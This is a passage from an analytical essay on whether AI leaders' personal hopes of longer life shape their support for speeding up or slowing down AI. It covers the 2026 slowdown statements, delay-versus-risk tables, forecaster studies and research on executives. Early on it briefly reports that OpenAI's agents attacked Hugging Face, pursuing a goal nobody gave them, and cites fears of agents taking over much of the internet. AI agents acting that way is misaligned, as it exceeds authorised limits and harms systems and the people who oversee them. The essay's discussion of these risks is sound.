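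Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed the statement. So did Schulman, whose vote had helped decide the launch of ChatGPT and who now works at Thinking Machines. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the statement calls for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary, so a person could sign it without wanting to slow down yet. OpenAI's own statement of support, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, likewise refers to pacing AI "at some point in the future".

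The same month, Altman said that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused its own model training because of the attack, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause is better evidence of patience than most of the release delays because it halted training, though it was also a response to an emergency.

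Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries then agree on standards and limits, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to letting evaluators in.

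*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). He added that the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American companies (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction.

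On 30 November the companies repeated the appeal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI may improve AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Hassabis, now Google DeepMind's chair, endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

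In OpenAI's memo, Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control of its own future. This is surprising from Brockman, who earlier that month had spoken of death becoming a choice. Someone relying on superintelligence to escape death would find that promise hard to make. It would be easier for someone who expects AI short of superintelligence to find the cures, and the memo lists finding treatments among the things AI already helps with.

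### Amodei's reasons for speed and for slowing down

Of the documents here, Amodei's two essays come closest to weighing a personal hope against a risk decision. Near the start of the September essay, he says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and adds, "I feel the urgency personally." He mentions his father's death and says he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. In the November essay, he says he became a biologist hoping to treat diseases that had affected "my family and me".

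A serious illness should make a leader with a survival motive less willing to wait. Amodei has had one, and he is asking for a slower pace. But the September essay doesn't give a date where it mentions the illness, so outsiders can't compare his decisions before and after it. A person who has recovered also has many years to lose in a catastrophe.

Amodei's argument against stopping or pausing AI rests partly on his hopes for medicine. He calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks AI can be built safely. In the second reason, he openly counts cures against a longer delay. But he is counting benefits to everyone, and the first reason would lead a leader with no interest in medicine to the same conclusion. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safety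 was impossible.

### Whom a slowdown would cost

Support for a slowdown would be strong evidence against the survival motive only if a slowdown reduced these leaders' chances of living longer, and for most of them it probably wouldn't. The one-year rule derived earlier from Bostrom's paper gives the smallest cut in catastrophe risk that would make a year's delay worthwhile for someone whose only goal is to live as long as possible. The table applies this rule to average people of five ages, using the same illustrative death rates as before.

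| Age in late 2026 | Cut needed if the risk is 20% | Cut needed if the risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 41 (Altman) | 0.17 points | 0.21 points |
| 43 (Amodei) | 0.21 points | 0.25 points |
| 50 (Hassabis) | 0.38 points | 0.45 points |
| 55 (Musk) | 0.59 points | 0.70 points |
| 78 (Kurzweil) | 3.2 points | 3.8 points |

Suppose a year of extra safety work removes a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 20%, the year removes 2 percentage points, and everyone in the table except a person of Kurzweil's age should want the delay. If the risk is 5%, it removes half a point, and a 55-year-old should object too. If the risk is 1%, all five should object. The calls to slow down therefore count against the idea that these leaders want AI to extend their lives and think the danger is negligible. They are consistent with a survival motive in a middle-aged leader who takes the danger seriously.

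The timing also fits Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying models that weak would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He says today's models can teach researchers a great deal, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A leader who thought only of his own survival might have opposed the 2023 letter and supported the 2026 one for the same reasons.

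### Fourteen days alone, sixty to ninety together

The length of the delays better distinguishes the two explanations. Amodei wants a law that would bar a much more capable model from helping to improve its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Acting alone, Anthropic will wait 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow over time.

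Fear of death can hardly explain the difference. Even if waiting 90 days instead of 14 delayed every cure in the world by 76 days, it would add about 0.05 percentage points to an average 43-year-old's chance of dying. The added risk would be smaller still if Anthropic waited alone, because rivals would keep working towards the same cures. But Anthropic could lose its competitive position. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He also writes that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

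Anthropic may have other reasons for starting small. It describes the 14 days as an experiment, and a company acting alone also improves safety less, because its rivals' models remain as dangerous as before. Either reason could matter to a leader with or without a survival motive.

Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer absurdly small. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where nobody could stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days. On the same assumption, the waits Amodei wants in law would add 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two he hopes for. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its rivals do. He is among the writers who want the companies to stop unilaterally and tell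 the world why.

Anthropic has accepted a longer delay than the 14-day wait, putting off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz reports that no security incident forced the decision. This delay postpones the model itself, not just its sale. But an average person of Amodei's age has only about a 0.03% chance of dying in six weeks, so a leader with a survival motive could easily have agreed to it.

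### Cheap words and regulatory capture

A leader can also call for a slowdown without expecting one. VandeHei and Allen note that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement, while the models kept getting more powerful. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the White House on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such an accord requires little of an impatient leader, so signing it doesn't prove much about him.

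Appeals for restraint may even be good for business. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company can gain from rules that make it harder to catch. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when Amodei announced the 14-day wait. Prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't think the plan would do the company much harm.

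David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from smaller ones. He argued that a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of testing and auditing, but businesses with many small custom models can't. VandeHei and Allen answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic.

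Parts of the plan fit Sacks's explanation badly. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) approvingly quotes Amodei as saying that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying the new law shouldn't protect AI companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would more likely ask for the opposite. But Sacks could be right about the fixed costs even if Amodei has no such intention.

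Mowshowitz complains instead that Anthropic keeps racing while it asks everyone to slow down. Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field, but he argues that rivals copy a leading company's good practices because job candidates and customers ask for them. Mowshowitz replies that a company could set an example from second place, and Amodei agrees that it could, though less powerfully. If Sacks, Karpf or Mowshowitz is right, the calls to slow down are less sincere or less useful than they look. But the three critics attribute this to commercial advantage or a mistaken strategy, not to a leader's wish to live longer.

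### Research on ageing at OpenAI

An interest in longevity is visible in one kind of decision, the choice of what a company works on. In January 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI had built a small protein-design model, GPT-4b micro, with Retro Biosciences, the longevity company that Altman funded. Retro wanted better versions of the Yamanaka factors, a set of proteins that can return an adult cell to a youthful, stem-cell-like state. The process is slow and usually works in fewer than one cell in a hundred. The changes the model suggested to two of the proteins made them more than 50 times as effective, by preliminary laboratory measures.

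Retro had approached OpenAI about a year earlier. OpenAI told the magazine that Altman wasn't directly involved and that it never makes decisions based on his other investments. Both companies said no money had changed hands. Outsiders can't check how much his interest influenced the work, since researchers may well choose projects they expect their chief executive to like. He has a conflict of interest either way, because a success would benefit a company he had funded.

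OpenAI's later health programmes were broader. In May 2025 it published HealthBench, a test it developed with 262 doctors to measure how well AI models answer medical questions. In October 2025 the foundation that controls OpenAI committed $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting against the dangers of AI. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records to the chatbot. Altman sits on the foundation's board, but these projects would appeal equally to someone with a general wish to cure disease or a company looking for customers.

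Deciding to study ageing doesn't necessarily mean accepting more danger. The Retro project didn't require OpenAI to shorten a test, weaken a safeguard or launch a frontier model early, and OpenAI didn't release the protein model to the public. Work on biology can still be dangerous, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists biological capability among the dangers it tracks. But by Bostrom's reasoning, progress such as a narrow tool for rejuvenating cells should let a person who wants to live wait longer for AGI.

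But the project could also give a leader who hopes to live longer a reason to keep improving general models. OpenAI developed GPT-4b micro from a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, one of its general models, and better general models may keep leading to better tools for biology. To show that this reason had affected a risk decision, a critic would need a case in which OpenAI relaxed a safeguard or rejected a delay for the sake of biological research.

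## Comparing developers with different hopes

Comparing people who differ in how much they want to live longer may give some idea of what OpenAI would have done under a chief executive with no such interest, which the company's records can't show. If the survival motive determines how fast people want AI to be developed, those who badly want to live longer should favour faster development than those without that wish.

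The comparison requires knowing whether each developer hopes to live much longer and how fast they want AI to advance. A hope counts only if it concerns the developer's own life or their family's, so a wish to cure strangers doesn't qualify. Desired pace means what the developer has argued for or tried to do, because the speed a company reaches also depends on its money and chips.

| | Favours speed | Favours caution |
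|---|---|---|
| Strong hope of longer life | Kurzweil (2024; 2023), Sevilla (2025; 2025), Thiel? (2023; about 2010) | Yudkowsky (2010; 2025), Buterin (2021; 2025), Johnson? (2026; 2025) |
| No known hope | Liang (2024; 2026), Musk as founder of xAI (2022; 2023), Zuckerberg? (2016; 2025) | Bengio? (none; 2025), Musk as signatory of the pause letter? (2022; 2023) |

The first year in each bracket dates the evidence about the person's hopes, and the second dates the evidence about pace. A question mark means the entry is doubtful. Altman and Amodei are missing because they fit neither column. Both compete to release the strongest models, but in 2026 they called for everyone to slow down together.

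### People who want long lives and fast AI

Kurzweil didn't mention his own lifespan when he refused to sign the 2023 pause letter. Sevilla gave his own benefit as a reason to develop AI faster, but only within limits on risk. Neither man decides when a frontier model comes out.

An unnamed person arguing with Yudkowsky on X held a more extreme view. *Cryonics support is a cached thought?*, a LessWrong discussion about freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, quotes the exchange. The person "really" wanted to live forever. They thought there was only a small chance that AGI would spare humanity and cure ageing, but an even smaller chance of curing ageing in our lifetimes without AGI. Critics attribute the same gamble to AI leaders, but nothing connects this person to an AI company.

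Peter Thiel is a doubtful case. According to Fortune (2023), he confirmed in May 2023 that he had signed up for cryonics, but called it "an ideological statement" and said he didn't necessarily expect it to work. The evidence for his view on the pace of AI development is his early funding of DeepMind, but an investor can back a company for profit or out of curiosity without having a view on how fast the field should move.

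### People who want long lives and slower AI

For decades, Yudkowsky has wanted people to live very long lives. In 2010 he wrote that parents who could afford to sign their children up for cryonics but didn't were "lousy". He is also among the strongest opponents of building superintelligence now. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They want to wait because they expect a rushed superintelligence to kill everybody, including the sick people it was supposed to save.

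Yudkowsky and Soares think there are alternatives to building superintelligence now or never building it. Ordinary medical research can continue without superintelligence, and specialised AI can speed it up. People who would die before the cures arrive could have their brains preserved. Yudkowsky and Soares describe risking everyone's life for one's own immortality as "mustache-twirling villainy". They advise people with that motive, like everyone else, to sign up for brain preservation because they think the odds are better.

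Whether preservation offers better odds than launching AI now depends on how dangerous AI is. One participant in the LessWrong discussion gives a preserved person a 5% chance of revival. A host of the podcast Bankless put Yudkowsky's estimate of the catastrophe risk at about 99.9%. On those figures, someone about to die has a 0.1% chance of surviving if AI launches now, and preservation gives them 50 times that chance. If the catastrophe risk is 20%, launching gives them an 80% chance, 16 times the chance from preservation.

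Yudkowsky once spent several years trying to bring about AI as quickly as possible, but stopped when he realised that making it safe would take separate work. He still dreams of a transhumanist future. His case is more informative than a comparison between two different people, since his background and hopes stayed the same while his view of the danger changed. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* argues that he and Soares would regard never building superintelligence as a catastrophe in itself. The article presents this as a criticism, but it supports placing Yudkowsky among people with strong hopes.

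Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain platform Ethereum, called ageing the "final boss" in a 2021 podcast, according to TokenPost. *Vitalik Buterin Exclusive Interview* describes Zuzalu, a two-month gathering in Montenegro in 2023 for people working on longevity, AI and cryptocurrency. Buterin paid for much of it. Yet he fears that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity or permanently take away its power.

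Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, proposes a middle course of speeding up technology in general while giving priority to technologies that help people defend themselves over those that help people do harm. According to Bitcoinist, he reasons that superintelligence could arrive in as little as five years, leaving little room for error, so people must slow down dangerous technologies as well as speed up good ones. In April 2026, he debated Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the computing company Extropic, on whether anyone can or should steer AI progress (a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026)).

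Bryan Johnson, a technology founder, plans to live forever. He takes 30 pills a day and measures his body closely. In Bankless' *Bryan Johnson* (2025), he says AI is the entire reason for his movement, Don't Die, which treats existence as the highest virtue. He wants people to align AI with that principle, and thinks war, domination and the pursuit of profit may be the wrong conditions for creating a new form of intelligence.

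That sounds cautious, but he doesn't ask anyone to slow down. In October 2026 he told Axios that no human knows enough to say whether AI will lead to utopia, dystopia or extinction, and that humanity is "pretty resilient" (Fried and Mills, 2026, in *Longevity meets AI*). His placement in the table is therefore uncertain.

Johnson's case allows a small test of how illness affects patience for AI. Earlier in 2026, doctors diagnosed him with an incurable autoimmune disease, which should make someone with a survival motive less patient. He told Axios that living another 30 years could let him see AI cure the disease, slow or reverse his ageing, or both. Nothing in the interview suggests that he now wants AI sooner. But his medical team is already looking for a cure, and a disease that leaves him 30 years gives him little reason to hurry.

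Yudkowsky is 47, Johnson 49 and Buterin 32. The one-year rule from Bostrom's paper predicts that people of these ages will be cautious if they take the danger seriously. At the illustrative death rates, a 32-year-old who puts the catastrophe risk at 20% should accept a year's delay if it cuts the risk by at least 0.08 percentage points. Kurzweil, at 78, would need a cut about 40 times as large. The caution of Yudkowsky, Johnson and Buterin therefore refutes the simple claim that wanting a long life makes a person reckless, but not the claim that it makes an old person hurry.

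Hassabis isn't in the table because his hopes are for cures in general, but the length of a life affected one of his decisions. Drawing on Mallaby's biography, ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* recounts how Larry Page persuaded him to sell DeepMind to Google. Page argued that Hassabis could either spend the prime of his career raising the money he needed, or use Google's money and start the real work at once. The argument applies to anyone with a limited number of working years, and would have been weaker for someone who expected to live for centuries.

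ChinaTalk also reports that Hassabis resigned from Google in August 2026 to work on drug discovery at Isomorphic Labs. He evidently kept some role, since Axios described him in November as Google DeepMind's chair. Still, a leader with strong medical hopes moved towards a specialised company and away from the race to build general AI.

### Fast developers with no known hope of longer life

Liang Wenfeng founded the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In an interview published that May, he said that research at DeepSeek was "driven by curiosity". He wanted to test conjectures, such as the idea that human thought is essentially a process of language. He said he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for this research because basic research earns so little (Yu, 2023, in *The Madness of High-Flyer*).

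A year later, in a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he added a national reason, saying that Chinese AI couldn't remain a follower forever. He predicted that AGI would come in two, five or ten years, and in any case "in our lifetimes". Liang was answering a question about his forecast and said nothing about what AGI would do for him, though a person hoping for a cure might care about that timing more than anything else.

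The longest record of Liang's views is a leaked recording of a four-hour meeting with investors in 2026. Momentum Works, which published part of it in English, warns that he hasn't confirmed the recording. Two news reports give it some indirect support. Yicai, a state-owned news outlet, cited a transcript in reporting that he put AGI ahead of profit (The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*). Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek then suspended a fundraising round, days after remarks attributed to him about competition with the United States spread online.

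In the transcript, Liang says the first purpose of each model is to help DeepSeek build the next one, which he calls the fastest route to AGI. An investor asked whether DeepSeek would follow Anthropic into finance, law and healthcare. Liang answered that a general agent should come first and that "finance, doctor and so on" should have lower priority. Someone impatient for cures could give the same answer if he thought, as Mechanize's founders do, that general AI would find them sooner. But Liang talked about coding rather than cures, even though the question gave him an easy opportunity to mention them to people whose money he wanted.

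He has put a great deal of his own money behind his stated aims, supplying 40% of a 50-billion-yuan funding round in May 2026, according to Momentum Works. Yet ChinaTalk observes that he doesn't sound like he is in a hurry. His researchers rarely work overtime and spend about half their hours on projects they choose themselves. The dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours, so he may see too little danger to justify a delay, in which case he wouldn't need a hope of immortality to press ahead.

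Curiosity may not fully explain DeepSeek's speed. Fortune (2025) reports that High-Flyer turned towards advanced AI, a national priority, while it was under pressure from financial regulators. Founders also like to describe themselves as curious, as they like to talk about curing cancer. Still, none of the reasons on record for DeepSeek's speed depends on how long Liang expects to live.

Musk argued against very long lives in 2021 and 2022. In March 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause in AI development, as Mowshowitz recalls in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, and he founded xAI the same year. His actions that year therefore suggest both caution and risk-taking, though his view of long life had not changed. The signature is doubtful evidence of caution because he registered xAI in Nevada the same month, so he may have wanted his rivals to pause while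 he caught up.

Zuckerberg's stated medical hope was for other people. In 2016 he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, set out to help cure, prevent or manage all disease by the end of the century, when he would be 116. They have since said that AI could make this possible much sooner. He might now expect to benefit himself, so the entry is doubtful. He has been clear about pace, telling the podcast Access in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars was a smaller risk than being late to superintelligence.

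Microsoft and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, also compete to build strong models. The table leaves out both companies because a company's speed isn't evidence of what its leaders privately hope for.

### Caution with no known hope

Many academics want to slow AI down for reasons unrelated to their own lifespans. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and the most cited researcher in AI, supported the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

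Bengio acknowledged that advanced AI could help solve major global problems. But he argued that scientists must first learn to design systems that cannot harm people, whether through misaligned goals or misuse, and that the public should have a much stronger say. According to Mowshowitz, 64% of people in the organisers' polling agreed with the statement's position and 5% preferred the existing approach.

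The statement doesn't record whether its signatories wanted to live longer. Bengio might hope for a very long life without having said so publicly, so his entry is doubtful, as almost any academic's would be. This is the weakest part of the comparison, because people outside the longevity movement seldom have a reason to discuss the subject.

### What the table can and cannot show

Yudkowsky and Buterin strongly hope to live longer but don't favour speed. Even one clear case like this is enough to show that the hope isn't sufficient to make a person favour speed. Liang and Musk favour speed without expressing any such hope, so it doesn't appear to be necessary either.

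Finding people in every cell of the table doesn't show that the hope makes no difference. Suppose the hope raised the share of leaders who favour speed by half, from 40% to 60%. Among 100 leaders with the hope and 100 without it, 40 with the hope would still be cautious and 40 without it would still favour speed, so every cell would have examples. Measuring the effect would require a list of leaders compiled without knowledge of their hopes, but the people in this table were chosen to illustrate its cells.

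People who join AI companies may also share the hope more often than outsiders do. Cryonics sign-ups are a rough indicator. A participant in the LessWrong discussion guesses that only a few thousand people worldwide have signed up, and that it has never been common even on that forum. Kurzweil and Thiel have both made cryonics plans, and Altman put down a deposit with a similar service. Three is a lot for a small circle of AI founders and backers, although journalists write about these arrangements because they are unusual. Johnson is in group chats with some of the AI chief executives, so they can easily encounter ideas about living forever.

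If most leaders in the industry share the hope, comparing them will reveal little about its effect, because there will be few leaders without it to compare them with. The way people enter the industry could even hide the effect. If people joined either because they hoped for cures or because they loved to compete, nearly all the staff without the hope would be competitive and would push for speed. The hopeful staff would look patient beside them, even if the hope had made each of them less patient.

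Developers also influence one another, so their speeds aren't independent. Liang told Yu that DeepSeek's hiring began at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular, and that he planned to replicate GPT-4 while studying it. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 advanced chips in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but he said GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had made the need for so much computing power clear. If a hope of living longer had started the race, people without it might still have joined to avoid falling behind, and the cell with Liang, Musk and Zuckerberg would look the same.

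The people who were there at the start are therefore the most informative. The reasons on record for OpenAI's founders and Hassabis don't include their own survival. Thiel is the most likely exception. He told The Telegraph in 2014 that most people accept or deny death and that he would "prefer to fight it", and he was one of DeepMind's first backers. But no record of his reasons for that investment connects it to his views on death.

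## Statistical studies of AI forecasts and of chief executives facing death

There are too few AI developers for statistical analysis, so researchers measuring how the prospect of death affects judgement have to study larger groups. Some have tested whether people fit their forecasts of AI's arrival to their own lifespans. This matters because the hope of being saved by AI can influence only people who expect it to arrive in time. Others have examined what chief executives of ordinary companies do after a death or serious illness reminds them that they will die.

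### A lost tally from 1993

In 1993 the computer scientist Pattie Maes gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at Ars Electronica, a technology and art conference in Linz, Austria. She had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted that humans would download their minds into computers, and compared the date each person gave with the year that person would turn 70. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose account appears in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013), recalled that the dates matched for every one of them, so the technology would arrive just in time for each person.

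In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, named this observation the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. The law is a conjecture that people expect a life-saving technology to arrive just before they would otherwise die. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Kelly said that Maes's data no longer existed, so nobody can check how many people Maes counted or how closely the dates matched. Kelly also searched for predictions of the Singularity, but found only that many people expected it within their lifetimes.

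Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that hope had distorted anyone's forecast. People who expect mind uploading to arrive a century after their death have little reason to campaign for it, so those who discuss it in public will mostly be people who expect to benefit. Hope would then explain who speaks publicly about the technology, but not the dates they give.

If the law were true, it would help explain impatience, because people whose hopes shaped their forecasts would tend to see even a short delay as fatal.

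### Tests on published forecasts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, collected 257 published predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They concluded that the law was false for these data.

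They found more support for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 95 forecasts, 34 gave a date between 16 and 25 years ahead. This habit can easily look like the Maes–Garreau law, because a 55-year-old who says "twenty years" is naming a date when he will be 75, whether or not he is thinking about his death. To tell the two apart, researchers have to compare forecasters of different ages. If the law is right, a 30-year-old should say about 45 years and a 70-year-old about five.

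AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, made that comparison with a later version of the MIRI data. If everyone forecast AI for their own 75th birthday, the correlation between age and predicted time to AI would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, so age accounted for about 0.03% of the variation in forecasts.

A correlation near zero could hide two effects that cancel out. If young people are generally more optimistic about technology, their optimism would shorten their forecasts while their longer remaining lives would lengthen them. But the two effects would have to be almost exactly equal in size, and nothing in the data suggests that they are.

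Sotala made a separate count, assuming that everyone would live to 80. Of 65 forecasts, 31 put AI within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 later. Some people had made several forecasts, so he then counted only each person's earliest one. Of those 46 forecasts, 19 fell within the forecaster's lifetime.

The 19 repeat forecasts that he removed were more hopeful, with 12 of them putting AI within the forecaster's lifetime. Perhaps people who forecast repeatedly are mostly those who expect to live to see AI. Anyone who followed the subject through talks and magazines would hear from them more often and so might come to believe in the law. But with only 19 forecasts, the difference could easily be chance.

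Sotala also published the number of years between the forecast date and the expected death for 37 people. The other nine presumably had no recorded age but had named dates so distant that they would obviously be dead. Sorting the 37 differences into periods gives this result:

| Forecast date of human-level AI | Number of people |
|---|---|
| More than 30 years before expected death | 3 |
| 21–30 years before | 3 |
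| 11–20 years before | 3 |
| 0–10 years before | 9 |
| 1–10 years after | 5 |
| 11–20 years after | 4 |
| 21–50 years after | 2 |
| More than 50 years after | 8 |

The largest group, nine people, predicted that AI would arrive in the last ten years of their expected lives, three times as many as in the decade before. A supporter of the law could reasonably cite this peak, but it depends on two people who named the exact year of their expected death. If those two count as too late, seven people fall in the ten years before death and seven in the ten years that start with it.

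The result also depends on the assumed lifespan, which Maes set at 70. If the 37 people expected to die at 70 instead of 80, only five would have forecast AI for their last ten years. The habit of saying "twenty years" would produce some clustering anyway. For forecasters who expect to live to 80, a date twenty years away falls in the last decade of life if they are between 50 and 60, and at or shortly after their expected death if they are between 60 and 70.

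Nineteen of the 37 people expected human-level AI to arrive only after their deaths, and eight of them expected to miss it by more than half a century. These forecasts are harder to reconcile with wishful thinking, because someone who adjusted a forecast in the hope of being saved wouldn't choose such a date. However, Kelly's law is about favourable predictions, and some people in this collection may have had no wish to see human-level AI. A fairer test would include only those who looked forward to it.

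Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, identified another problem with the MIRI data. When Armstrong and Sotala compared experts with non-experts, they mistook a spreadsheet column recording how each person had arrived at a forecast for one recording whether that person was an expert. Both agreed. The mistake doesn't affect the lifespan test, which didn't use that column, or the total of 34 forecasts in the 16–25 year range.

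In Grace's post, Armstrong also sorted the forecasters by occupation. He found that 54% of forecasts by people working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The AGI group's forecasts were much like those of futurists. Hope might have made the AGI researchers optimistic, but people who expect AGI soon also have more reason to work on it. The researchers' ages can't show whether their optimism came before or after they started working on AGI.

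### Why human-level AI may be the wrong date to test

Human-level AI wouldn't by itself save anyone from dying. AI Impacts points out that the law rests on the idea that people want to believe they will escape death, so it should apply most strongly to technologies that could save them directly, such as mind uploading. Someone could give an unbiased date for human-level AI and still be too hopeful about how soon a cure for ageing would follow, and the MIRI data would not show this.

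Forecasting when human-level AI will arrive is an even poorer test now, because anyone who agrees with Brockman that OpenAI has already reached AGI has lived to see it, whether they are 30 or 75. People of different ages can still disagree about when AI will slow or end ageing.

Kurzweil's forecast fits the law well, since he will be about 81 when he expects longevity escape velocity. Amodei will still be around 50 when he expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases, so his forecast doesn't fit. Izpisua Belmonte of Altos Labs contradicts the law, since he doesn't expect to live to see even one of the main signs of ageing reversed. Three people are too few to generalise from, but they show that even people who work towards longer lives don't all forecast success in time for themselves.

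A better study would ask people of many ages when AI will be able to do any scientist's work and when a treatment will stop ageing. Subtracting one date from the other would remove much of the optimism that some people have about all technology. If hope affects the forecasts, the gap should be shorter for older people. The researchers could then ask the same people how long a pause in AI development they would accept, to see whether those with more hopeful forecasts are less willing to wait.

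Such a study would still measure beliefs rather than decisions. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. That would test wishful thinking more broadly, but a positive result could have several causes. For example, someone who expects AI soon may join a company that builds it and then come to think well of it.

### After a director dies

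Studies of executives bear more directly on risk decisions because they measure what companies did. Most rely on *mortality salience*, a heightened awareness that one will die. Researchers can't randomize the death of a colleague, but they can look for deaths the chief executive didn't cause and compare the company with similar ones where nobody died.

Chen, Crossland and Huang (2019), in *That Could Have Been Me*, identified 755 deaths of company directors between 1990 and 2013, and had 330 left after dropping private companies and those with missing data. They then paired each company with one that had no such death but was similar in size, profitability, number of directors, and the ages of its directors and chief executive. Strict matching reduced the sample to 89 deaths. For each pair, they compared up to four years before the death with up to four years after it.

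They measured social responsibility by counting a company's good practices in six areas: community relations, diversity, treatment of employees, the environment, human rights and product quality. After a director's death, the count rose by an average of 0.372 more than at the matched company. That is 57% of the average score, although the average was low. The increase is equivalent to somewhat more than a third of the companies each adding one good practice.

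The increase was larger when the director had joined during the chief executive's tenure, which suggests a closer relationship made the death affect the chief executive more. It was also larger after a sudden death, though only 12 of the 89 deaths were sudden. The researchers found no meaningful difference between the two groups of companies in the years before the deaths. They also accounted for directors joining and leaving, because a new director might have changed company policy for unrelated reasons.

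Two results suggest that the executives themselves had changed. Social responsibility scores also rose at other companies where they were directors, and the executives joined slightly more nonprofit boards. Chen and colleagues think a colleague's death leads people to reconsider their priorities and want to do something lasting for others.

A similar change in an AI leader might not do much for safety. Most of the measurable improvement was in diversity, product quality and the treatment of employees. The combined rise in scores for community relations, human rights and the environment was too small to distinguish from chance. Safer AI mainly protects people outside the company, so an AI leader who reacted like these executives might treat employees better without testing models any longer. The score counts companies' practices, so it can't show whether they spent more.

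In INSEAD Knowledge's *When Awareness of Death Improves Corporate Prosocial Behaviour*, Chen gives the example of Richard, a manufacturing executive who learned that a director he had helped recruit had died of a heart attack. Richard cut short a visit to the Philippines and flew home, and little was heard from him for weeks. The company still expanded in Asia, but more slowly and with an education programme for workers' families. One story can't establish a pattern, but a less aggressive timetable is close to what people mean when they ask AI companies to slow down.

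Acquisitions are a better measure of ambition. Buying another company is a large decision that chief executives seldom leave to others, and it tends to increase their pay and status. Shi, Hoskisson and Zhang (2017), in *Independent director death and CEO acquisitiveness*, found that chief executives of large American companies made fewer acquisitions, especially large ones, after an independent director died.

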